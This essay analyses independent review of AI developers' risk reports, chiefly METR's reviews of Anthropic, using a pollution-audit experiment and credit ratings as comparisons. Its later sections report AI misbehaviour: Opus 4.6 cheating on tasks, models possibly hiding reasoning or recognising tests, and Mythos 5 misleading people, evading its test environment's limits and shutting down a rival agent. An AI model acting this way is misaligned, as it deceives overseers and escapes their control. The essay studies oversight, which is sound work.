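- They sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "backchecks" but not where they would take place.
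- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings came closer to the backchecks.

The other plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers repeated readings at some of these plants too, without telling the auditors beforehand that they might do so.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The backchecks put the true share at 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making up figures that showed plants narrowly complying.

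If we treat the backchecks as the truth, we can calculate a minimum false-agreement rate from these numbers. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they passed at least 52 of every 59 plants that broke the particulate limit, or 88%. The rate was at least 65% across all the pollutants in the study, and at least 14% for the plants under the new rules.

Under the old rules, a regulator with no other information should have thought a plant's reading 44% likely to be over the limit. By Bayes' rule, learning that the plant's own auditor had passed it should have lowered that figure to 34% at best. Under the new rules, a pass could have lowered it from about 38% to about 8%. An auditor's agreement went from nearly uninformative to quite informative, although the auditors had the same kind of training and equipment as before.

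Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers had changed the rules. So the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Plants also polluted less under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of the other plants. For biochemical oxygen demand, which measures organic waste in water, that would be a difference of about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste water received no further treatment. The legal limit is 30 milligrams per litre. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

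The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the way the regulator punished violations. It often threatened to close plants more than ten times over the limit, or cut off their power, but was much gentler with those slightly over, so the dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an honest report.

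In any given year of the experiment, roughly 30% of the plants submitted no audit, even though the regulator could close them for it. Plants may have withheld audits selectively, as the researchers found signs that especially dirty plants under the old rules were among those that didn't submit.

### Does it matter who pays?

The researchers who ran the Gujarat experiment changed four things together and could not separate their effects, so the result does not show how much the source of auditors' pay mattered. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on designing AI audits, however, cites the experiment as evidence that auditors are more accurate when a common pool pays them instead of the firm they audit. The Gujarat researchers did find that auditors began reporting higher pollution as soon as the bonus for accuracy started, but they had not randomised its timing. They also doubted that central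 payment would achieve much alone, because a plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a favourable one.

Credit ratings provide a better test of whether payment affects a reviewer's judgment. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging bond issuers instead of the investors who used its ratings, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to match, but only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because S&P could expect higher fees or because the bond was of lower quality. The four-year gap makes this comparison cleaner than most, because the researchers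 could compare S&P with an agency that had already switched.

However, higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reinterprets the same episode and reports that the agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults. Both findings can be true if S&P had been too harsh on some bonds before the switch. Similarly, a reviewer who begins to agree more often may be endorsing more unsound determinations or may have stopped objecting to sound ones, and only the first makes the reviewer's agreement less informative. Telling which has happened requires comparing the verdicts with what later turned out to be true, as researchers can do with defaults.

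Being paid by someone other than the company under review does not guarantee neutrality either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors lean towards what those investors prefer, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. METR has no fee from a developer to protect, but its donors may have views about AI risk, which could push its judgements in either direction.

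### Where the comparison with AI fails

The researchers in Gujarat could discover that auditors were wrong by sending somebody else to the same chimney a few days later, but nobody can check the risk of a catastrophe that way. Suppose a developer says its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, a reviewer agrees, and the true figure is 1 in 100. A year without a catastrophe would still be 99% likely, compared with 99.99% if the developer were right, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.01. By that measure, a year without a catastrophe is weaker evidence for the developer's figure than the agreement of the reviewer who endorses 90% of unsound determinations.

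Nobody knows the false-agreement rate of any reviewer of catastrophic AI risk, including METR, so the 40% and 90% in the worked example could both be far off. Gujarat's auditors also had a numerical limit to check against, whereas a developer and a reviewer can agree that a risk is "very low" while having different levels of risk in mind. And the researchers had thousands of readings from hundreds of plants. The detailed reviews of AI risk reports would be too few to estimate a rate, even if the true answers were available.

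AI reviewers have some advantages over Gujarat's auditors. Many of those auditors seem not to have done the work, and nothing comparable has come to light about METR, which publishes its reasoning for others to criticise. A well-known reviewer in a small field also has more reputation to lose than one of dozens of audit firms competing on price. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in concentrated markets, but add that recent American history suggests concentration is not enough without regulatory oversight.

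Gujarat's plants may also have been more eager than AI developers to find lenient auditors because they feared punishment, whereas no regulator will close a developer over a bad review. But that fear is also why honest audits reduced pollution. A non-binding reviewer may therefore find it easier to be honest but struggle to get anyone to act.

The most useful lesson from Gujarat may be that who pays the reviewer is only part of the problem. METR's funding means developers pay no fee, but they have generally still chosen the reviewer, which the Gujarat researchers thought would undermine central payment. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a fund, financed mainly by the leading AI companies, that would address both problems by selecting assessors as well as paying them. They also want recognised bodies to accredit assessors, though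 accreditation would not by itself show how often an assessor endorses an unsound determination.

A second team can independently check parts of a risk determination. It can rerun a test of a model's capabilities, or measure how often the company's monitoring catches a staged act of sabotage. If the team can't reproduce figures that a reviewer accepted, readers have some reason to give that reviewer's agreement less weight. These checks work best on the factual claims that support a conclusion, which a reviewer working from documents is least able to verify.

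Another approach would be to test reviewers with planted errors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Similarly, a neutral body could give reviewers several risk reports, some with a false figure or a missing step in the argument, and count how many of the flawed ones they endorsed. This would measure the false-agreement rate only for mistakes that somebody had thought to plant, not how often reviewers would miss a danger that neither they nor the developer had imagined.

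## Who chooses the reviewers, how long do they get and who controls publication?

Nobody has measured how often any reviewer of AI risk endorses an unsound determination, so readers have to judge a review partly by who picked the reviewer, what the reviewer could see, how long the work took and whether the company could block publication. Anthropic's policy sets these terms, but METR has often reviewed Anthropic's reports on different ones.

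### What Anthropic has promised

In the version of its policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic commits to a full external review of a risk report only if both the report covers a model that Anthropic itself concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version is "significantly redacted". A version is significantly redacted if the company has cut information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone who reads only that version can't meaningfully judge whether to agree.

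The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted, so the trustees could do so against the executives' wishes. The policy gives the trustees no similar say over whether a model meets the threshold, which depends on Anthropic's own risk determination. An outside reviewer might well want to challenge that determination, but if Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model falls below the threshold, it has no duty to have an outsider check.

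A report with few redactions does not have to undergo external review, however capable the models it covers. Anthropic may expect the public to check such a report, though few people have both the time and the knowledge to test an argument as long as the August 2026 report, which ran to 186 pages by thezvi's count.

The duty also depends on a particular model crossing the threshold, but one way to meet the threshold is for the overall pace of AI progress to double. In November 2026, Anthropic declared its threshold for AI-assisted research met, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The July wording leaves it unclear whether such a declaration would require the company to commission a review of its next report.

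Many release decisions fall outside the external review requirement. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with each new model. It promises a separate risk analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, but the rules on external review apply only to the periodic reports.

Since version 3.2 of the policy took effect on 29 April 2026, the trust's trustees have also been able to request an external review of all or part of a risk report, regardless of the models' capabilities. They can ask for the review to be public or private.

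Anthropic selects the reviewer. According to its log of policy changes, it must consult the board and, since version 3.2, obtain the trust's approval. The trustees can reject a reviewer they consider too friendly, but the company decides whom to propose. The researchers in Gujarat restricted companies' choice much more by assigning auditors to plants at random.

Anthropic wants reviewers who understand tests for dangerous capabilities and how those tests can mislead. It also wants them to have reasons to be candid, which would rule out, for example, a team that relied entirely on Anthropic and its competitors for its income and standing. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither may the people who carry out the review or anyone above them in the organisation. These people also may not live with, or have a family or romantic relationship with, anyone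 at Anthropic.

These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts but allow some common ones. "Entirely" is a weak test, because an organisation that relied on AI companies for most of its income could still pass it. Anthropic doesn't mention friendships or past employment, which could matter in such a small field. It also doesn't rule out paying the reviewer a fee.

Under the full process, Anthropic sends the reviewer the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust. The company may cut passages from the reviewer's copy only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, for example if sharing a fact could make it lose the right to treat that fact as confidential. It says it would not cut a passage merely because it was sensitive or might leak. Anthropic may divide the report among several specialists, as long as at least one reviewer sees each section.

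Anthropic promises reviewers generous access to the report, but not to the evidence behind it. A reviewer who doubted a figure would have to ask for the underlying data, and Anthropic says only that it expects to spend "some time" answering follow-up questions.

Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report. If the company took the full week to send it and the reviewer took the full 30 days, the public would see the comments 37 days after the board and the trust received the report. The executives would have approved it even earlier. Anthropic says it will try to work toward completing reviews before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

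The publication terms are the strongest part of the policy. Reviewers must protect confidential information, such as trade secrets, national security matters and details of a model's architecture, cost or size. Anthropic promises that they otherwise "will not be restricted in what they can publish", so it could remove confidential details but not the reviewers' opinions. Reviewers may also criticise the company's conduct during the review.

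### The terms METR accepted

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk determinations between October 2025 and November 2026. The first covered the 2025 pilot. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, followed in March 2026, and *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* followed in May. The last two reviews, published in October and November, each covered one section of Anthropic's August 2026 report.

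None of these reviews seems to have been compulsory. All five appeared before Anthropic declared that its threshold for AI-assisted research had been met, and the trust had not requested a review of the August report when thezvi wrote about it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations the company might face later. Anthropic's promises about publication apply to the full review process, so a review it commissions voluntarily can have weaker terms.

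| Review | Who chose the reviewer | Fee | Access | Dates | Anthropic's control over publication | Changes to the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Anthropic | None | Unredacted report, internal critique, test data, written answers, one employee interview | Began 20 August 2025, published 28 October | Review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement | None by Anthropic |
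| METR, March 2026 | Anthropic | None | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Began 11 February, published 12 March | Redaction and a general veto | METR reworded one minor objection to hide a confidential detail |
| METR, May 2026 | Anthropic | None | One section of the report, plus other non-public materials | Covered the report as of 27 April, published in May | Not stated in METR's summary | Not stated in METR's summary |
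| Jurkovic and colleagues, 20 October 2026 | Anthropic | None | Internal version of the report only | Published 67 days after the report | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions, minor changes after Anthropic's comments |
| METR, 5 November 2026 | Anthropic | None | Private version of the report and extensive other non-public data | Published 83 days after the report | Redaction of non-public information | METR describes the redactions that were important to its conclusions |

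The choice and payment columns are the same throughout because Anthropic chose METR each time and METR accepts no funding from AI companies. Access varied much more.

In 2025, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers to its checklist of assumptions, to look for misrepresentations. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the company's answers. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more "effective compute" it had used to train newer models, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms.

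Confidentiality limited whom the reviewers could consult. Anthropic initially shared the 2025 report with only a small team at METR, which could not yet discuss it with the rest of METR's core staff. The team also received permission to talk to Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, about what it had seen in an early version of Claude Opus 4. Without such permission, two outside groups could each have part of the evidence for a problem and be unable to combine it.

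Access to the August 2026 report differed sharply between METR's two reviews, which came out only 16 days apart. Jurkovic and colleagues used only Anthropic's internal version of the report to assess its section on misalignment, which ran to more than 60 pages, and called their review "relatively lightweight". For the November review, on automated research, METR also had extensive non-public data, because the review was part of a larger study of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers for that study.

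So saying that METR reviewed the August report could mean that three people read one long section or that METR investigated another in much more depth. Neither review covered the section on chemical and biological weapons, which contained the report's most serious disclosure, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The full process would have required Anthropic to give every section to at least one outside reviewer.

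### Vetoes and edits

METR reviewed the 2025 pilot under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic could read the review before publication. They had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check it for confidential information, not judge METR's conclusions. METR reported that Anthropic changed nothing and that the process did not alter METR's conclusions or tone.

Anthropic had broader powers over the March 2026 review. It could redact sensitive information and veto the whole review. METR attributed the veto power to the process still being a pilot. METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Claude Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor in scale and training. It said this was the only redaction and that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information.

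Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report. This made the veto less dangerous, because readers could have noticed if an announced review had never appeared.

METR wrote in March that it wanted future publication reviews to cover only redactions, without a general veto. Anthropic still held a veto over the review of 20 October, more than three months after publishing a policy that promised reviewers much more freedom. Jurkovic and colleagues said that Anthropic had engaged them before it announced its new arrangements for independent evaluators, and that they expected different terms in future. They made small changes to wording, clarity and methodology in response to Anthropic's comments, but did not change any conclusions.

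The terms of the November review were closer to what METR had asked for. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on it. Readers still can't see the redacted evidence, but they can tell which conclusions to treat with more caution.

These disclosures come almost entirely from METR. Readers can learn that a veto existed because METR disclosed it and Anthropic allowed it to. A less careful reviewer might accept the same terms without disclosing them, so the lack of a disclosed veto is weak evidence that none existed.

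### Reviews that came after the decision

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and published its sabotage report on 10 February. METR says its official review began on 11 February, when Anthropic shared what METR calls a draft of the report. Customers had been using the model for six days by then, so that review could not have affected the decision to release it.

METR worked quickly once it had the report, sending Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, two weeks after starting. Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March, and the next day METR submitted an updated review, along with the original, for Anthropic's publication review. Both came out on 12 March, 35 days after the model's release. More than half of the review period therefore came after METR finished its first draft.

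The 2025 review took longer, with 69 days between its official start and publication. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 in May of that year, about three months before METR officially began. A few METR employees had already commented informally, as individuals, on earlier drafts of the risk report. Such early comments can correct mistakes while a company is still forming its view, but the reviewer may later be judging an argument that its own staff helped to shape.

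According to The Next Web, Anthropic published its August 2026 report on 14 August, and the report covered the period to 15 July. METR's reviews of it appeared 67 and 83 days after publication, or 97 and 113 days after the end of that period. The report's misalignment section concentrated on Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Four days after METR's November review, Anthropic was already describing a newer release, Claude Mythos 5.2.

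These gaps do not by themselves show that METR missed a deadline, because Anthropic's 30-day deadline runs from the date the reviewer receives the report and applies only to the full process, not to every review the company arranges. But a careful review can quickly go out of date. Anthropic may publish a new risk report after only three months, so a review that appears on day 83 may be current for just over a week.

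A late review could still affect whether a company keeps a model on sale, how it uses the model internally, or what it does with the next one. It can also draw on more evidence, as happened in March and in METR's May review. METR said it would have been less confident about Claude Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without a major incident.

The release date may also be the wrong deadline for some dangers. Anthropic's policy treats sabotage as most relevant in the near term to models that AI companies use extensively themselves, since those models could interfere with the training and testing of their successors. A company can use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it. METR (2026) considers periodic assessment of a whole company more promising than a review timed to each model's release. Such an assessment would also cover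 internal models, but it would have to finish before the company made a decision in order to influence that decision.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

Other developers' published terms mostly cover model tests, with much less on reviews of a company's written conclusions. In late 2024, British and American government institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

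OpenAI described its terms for outside assessors in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they plan to publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay them and says that payment never depends on the results.

A company's check for accuracy can catch mistakes, such as a misread test or a description of a safeguard that the company has since replaced. However, it is harder to limit than a check for secrets. It is usually clear whether a sentence reveals a model's size, but a company that dislikes an assessor's interpretation of an ambiguous result can easily call it an error. The assessor is better protected if the company can only suggest corrections and the assessor decides whether to make them.

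METR accepted tighter control when it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025. It disclosed in its report that it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information. In return, METR learned things it could not have found by testing the model alone. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about the model, and METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers had made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR later used a similar checklist with Anthropic.

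The exchange was probably worthwhile for METR, since an evaluator who doesn't know how a company trained a model can easily misinterpret the model's behaviour. It was less clearly worthwhile for readers, who received a better-informed report but only after the company had approved it.

METR obtained more freedom in the pilot assessment it began in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Earlier agreements had required company approval, but none of the four companies had the right to approve METR's industry-wide report. METR also stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had not withheld other information important to its conclusions. A reviewer that works with several companies may be able to insist on better terms, because a company that refused them would stand out from its competitors. Using the same terms for every company also makes it easier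 to compare what each one allowed.

Google and xAI have published less about their arrangements with outsiders. When Google announced Gemini 3 in November 2025, it named several outside assessors, including Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute, but did not explain what they could publish without its consent. In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), xAI wrote that it might give unredacted versions of its safety publications to qualified outside testers or government agencies, which leaves the decision with xAI each time. Meta has accepted outside scrutiny at least once, in METR's pilot, on terms that gave it no right to approve the main report.

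### Reasons for secrecy and speed

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private, such as trade secrets and details of their safeguards. ETV Bharat reported that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended the heavy redactions in METR's study of AI-driven research partly by arguing that the missing details could show others how to go faster.

METR has generally accepted such reasons. It called Anthropic's publication review in 2025 a reasonable expectation, given how sensitive the material was. In March 2026, METR examined all five redactions in the public version of the sabotage report. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought disclosing any of the five passages would have done the company some harm and added little to the public's understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have released part of one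 passage with little harm.

Confidentiality causes more trouble when private information settles an argument. METR objected that Anthropic had not explained why Claude Opus 4.6 refused fewer requests to help with AI safety research than earlier models had. Anthropic then explained this to METR privately, and METR withdrew the objection without telling readers the explanation. METR may well have been right to withdraw it, but readers can't check this and have to trust its judgement. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included each piece of privately shared information in the report.

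None of these reasons requires a general veto. A company can protect a trade secret by removing the sentence that contains it, and METR's November terms allowed Anthropic to do this. A veto also lets the company suppress a conclusion that contains no secret. The veto may have made executives more willing to try an unfamiliar kind of review, which would be a reason to allow it in a first pilot. That reason gets weaker each time the company repeats the review.

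The main argument for speed is competition. Anthropic argues in its policy that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. A developer might make the same argument against holding back a model until a reviewer has finished, although a delay of a few weeks would set it back far less than an indefinite pause.

Competition has already shortened some tests. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months in the past. People who had tested GPT-4 said they had six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A few days later, METR published its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and warned that it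 had tested the model in a relatively short time with only simple tools. It expected that more effort could have drawn better performance from the model.

Rushed tests tend to be too reassuring, because testers who haven't learned how to get the best performance from a model will underestimate what it can do. Rushed reviews of a written argument have a similar problem, because finding a possibility missing from the argument usually takes longer than confirming that the stated ones make sense.

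Anthropic has acknowledged this problem in its own testing. It said the three-day delay it reported in October 2024 had let its staff draw out the models' abilities more fully. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Anthropic now asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days, though they start with much less knowledge of its models than its own staff had.

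## What have reviews changed in developers' reports and decisions?

A reviewer with a month to work can often get a developer to rewrite a paragraph. It is harder to get one to run a new experiment, change its conclusion or hold back a model. The effects of reviews so far can be sorted into four levels:

- **Wording.** The developer clarifies its text, adds a caveat or sets out its argument differently.
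- **Evidence.** A new fact, test or correction becomes part of the case.
- **Stated conclusion.** The developer changes its risk rating, or its view on whether a model has crossed a threshold.
- **Action.** The developer delays, restricts, retrains or withdraws a model, or adds a safeguard.

A higher-level change isn't always more valuable. Correcting one factual error could matter more than changing "very low" to "low", and a company could add a safeguard without editing its report. But a reader who wants to know whether review affects decisions will look mainly for changes to conclusions and actions.

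Most of the public information about these effects comes from METR, which has an interest in showing that its work made a difference. Anthropic read METR's reviews before publication and could have disputed any false claim of credit. METR is therefore probably right about what changed, though it may overestimate how much the changes mattered.

### The 2025 pilot

METR reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report, which covered Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of the final 12 were new, so Anthropic had settled more than 11 of the original 23. It settled some by changing the report and others by explaining itself to METR.

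Some changes affected only the wording. For example, METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted information on how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. Anthropic added a statement that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute. The statement did not include the figure, which METR had been unable to verify.

A more important change concerned the reasoning that Claude models write out before they answer. Anthropic's argument depended partly on people and monitoring software being able to read this reasoning and detect bad intentions in it. They are less likely to detect them if the company has rewarded or penalized the model during training for the content of its reasoning. A model penalized whenever it writes about cheating may learn to leave cheating out of its reasoning but still cheat.

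METR's checklist therefore asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that it had not penalised the model for written reasoning about deception, scheming or cheating. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure "may not have been negligible", and revised parts of the report. It later described how it had dealt with such pressure in several models in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (the document describing that model and its test results).

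This changed the evidence. METR could hardly have made the discovery alone, because the relevant facts were in Anthropic's records, but it contributed by asking a precise question and then repeating it.

The episode is also a reason for caution about Anthropic's other answers. METR asked for more detail on five topics, and Anthropic's first answer on one of them proved doubtful. Five is a small sample, but METR did not follow up on every checklist item. Its single employee interview was not a strong check on this kind of error, because Anthropic seems to have been honestly mistaken and an employee can only report what they believe.

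The discovery weakened Anthropic's case. One of METR's three remaining significant issues was that Opus 4 might have learned to pursue bad goals without ever writing about them, especially under this kind of training pressure. METR also thought that the model might behave well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. Finally, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of future models.

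METR's review did not change Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. METR wrote that the possibility of bad reasoning that was not written out slightly reduced its confidence in that conclusion. It still agreed, because of experience with earlier models and because Opus 4 was not very capable.

The review may also have affected how Anthropic trained later models. METR had proposed that the company avoid unnecessary training pressure on written reasoning, and called it "promising" that Anthropic had suggested steps in this direction. But METR did not say that it had confirmed any change in training.

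Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team criticised the report at about the same time, so METR may not deserve credit for every improvement. The case for crediting METR is stronger for the discovery about training pressure, which METR traced directly to its own request.

### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it had two major disagreements with Anthropic's argument.

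The first was about Anthropic's tests for misaligned goals. Many of these put the model in artificial situations, including traps in which it could ignore bad behaviour by another copy of itself. METR expected that models could tell these situations were artificial, so good behaviour in them was weak evidence without further study. On a separate set of long software tasks, METR had also seen Opus 4.6 cheat in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice as often as its predecessor, though it warned that the comparison was not rigorous. If Anthropic's tests had missed some mild misbehaviour, they might have missed something worse. METR recorded itself as "Uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests.

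METR's second disagreement was that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Three of them first said that better tools were likely to make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and two said this was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, so its final count was zero.

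The respondents may have misunderstood the question the first time. But METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, and it could not tell how much without a better description of the process. If Anthropic followed up only with people who had given worrying answers, the number of worrying answers could only have fallen. METR also doubted that such a small survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities.

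Anthropic revised the report in response to METR's questions and draft review, and METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. One significant issue was that Anthropic had looked for the source of misaligned goals mainly in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions. METR pointed out that such goals could also come from initial training on huge amounts of text or later training on example answers. The other was that Anthropic had not said clearly enough which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally as claims that a test could disprove.

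These revisions changed METR's opinion of part of the argument. In its review of the February draft, METR "mostly" agreed that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, but it dropped the "mostly" in its review of the revised report.

Six significant issues and nine minor ones remained. To resolve several of the six, Anthropic would have needed new research, such as measuring how well the model could reason secretly after training to bring out that ability. Anthropic sent METR the revised report six days after receiving the draft review, which was enough time to rewrite an argument but hardly enough to run and check such experiments. In 2025, by contrast, 67 days passed between the first draft METR officially received and the last, and Anthropic had time to go back through its training records. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that a short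 review will mostly affect wording.

Lack of time doesn't explain every objection that Anthropic left unresolved. The company listed the assumptions behind its conclusion about similar future models, and METR wanted the list to include that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards than Anthropic's own. The 2025 report had included this assumption, and Anthropic could have restored it in a sentence or two, but the revised report still left it out.

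Anthropic also told METR privately that some of its own experiments had methodological flaws and had probably overstated the model's ability to complete a harmful side task without attracting attention. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report had undetected flaws.

The review's documented effects were therefore mostly changes in wording, with small additions to the evidence. It could still have led to action later, because METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. If Anthropic has done so, a future reviewer could confirm it far more easily than a claim about the model's hidden goals.

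### The incident Anthropic missed

METR's agreement in March was based partly on the lack of major incidents during Opus 4.6's first weeks of public use. Anthropic later discovered that it had not known about every incident involving the model.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 test records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some relevant records, which the company noticed in August only because it was gathering material to share with METR. Those records contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Opus 4.6.

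Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. It used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious. In all four incidents, the testers had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. So the incidents don't show that Claude knowingly set out to attack real organisations.

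METR could not have taken the January incident into account in March. The incident happened during a pre-release test, so it does not contradict what METR wrote about public use. But a lack of known incidents is weaker evidence if the company hasn't searched thoroughly for them. METR had made a similar point in 2025, when it recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering incidents, documenting them and sharing them with reviewers.

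This episode is good evidence for the defenders' view that companies find mistakes when they prepare material for outsiders, although it was an outside investigation of incidents rather than a review of a risk report. METR did not have to find the mistake. Someone gathering the same files for another reason might also have found it, but it is less clear that anyone at Anthropic would have had such a reason.

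### From "very low" to "low"

Between its February and August 2026 reports, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The change was unfavourable to the company, but it did not retract the earlier rating, because the August rating concerned newer models, mainly Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2.

Anthropic published the new rating in August, so the relatively lightweight review that Jurkovic and colleagues published on 20 October could not have caused the change. Any effect the review has had on Anthropic's assessments should appear in a later report.

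ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* attributes Anthropic's higher risk rating to how the models behaved in tests. Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work and tried to get around the limits of its test environment. In an experiment where several Claude agents competed in a shared workspace, it shut down a rival. The article also cites results from cybersecurity tests. It does not mention outside reviewers, though an earlier review might have contributed to the new rating.

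Some circumstantial evidence suggests that METR had an influence. In its August report, Anthropic listed as limitations that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed and might have stronger hidden abilities. METR had pressed both points in March. But Anthropic's own staff could have raised them too, and the behaviour of newer models would have made them hard to ignore. Unless Anthropic explains how it chose the rating, readers can't tell whether METR's criticism affected it.

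The timing of another changed conclusion more strongly suggests that external review played a part. Five days after METR said it was plausible that the July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, Anthropic declared that its threshold for AI-assisted research had been met. But Anthropic cited its own progress and forecasts as the reasons.

### OpenAI's open-weight models

OpenAI sought outside advice about its open-weight models, gpt-oss, because anyone can download and modify them and OpenAI can't take them back. To estimate the worst that a malicious user could do, it trained versions to be as dangerous as possible in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Few organisations could have afforded to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to examine its methods and results over several weeks, according to its post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external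 testing* (2025). Their advice led OpenAI to change the final training process, but OpenAI does not report that it changed its conclusion about the models' danger or its plans to release them. The post doesn't give the number of recommendations received, adopted or declined, but OpenAI says that the gpt-oss paper and system card record which ones it adopted and why it declined the others. METR (2025) also published a review of the methodology that October. Listing the reasons for each refusal is more useful than saying that feedback was helpful, because readers can judge whether the developer rejected only the expensive or inconvenient advice.

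### Has a review delayed a release?

None of these accounts describes a reviewer delaying or stopping a release. METR began its reviews of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 only after Anthropic had released the models. OpenAI's assessors had a better chance of affecting a release, since they gave advice while the company was still working on its final estimate of the danger.

Anthropic has held back models for other reasons. In a reply reprinted in full in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it offered them only to a limited set of partners for defensive work. Amodei described holding them back as commercially costly and did not mention an outside review as a reason.

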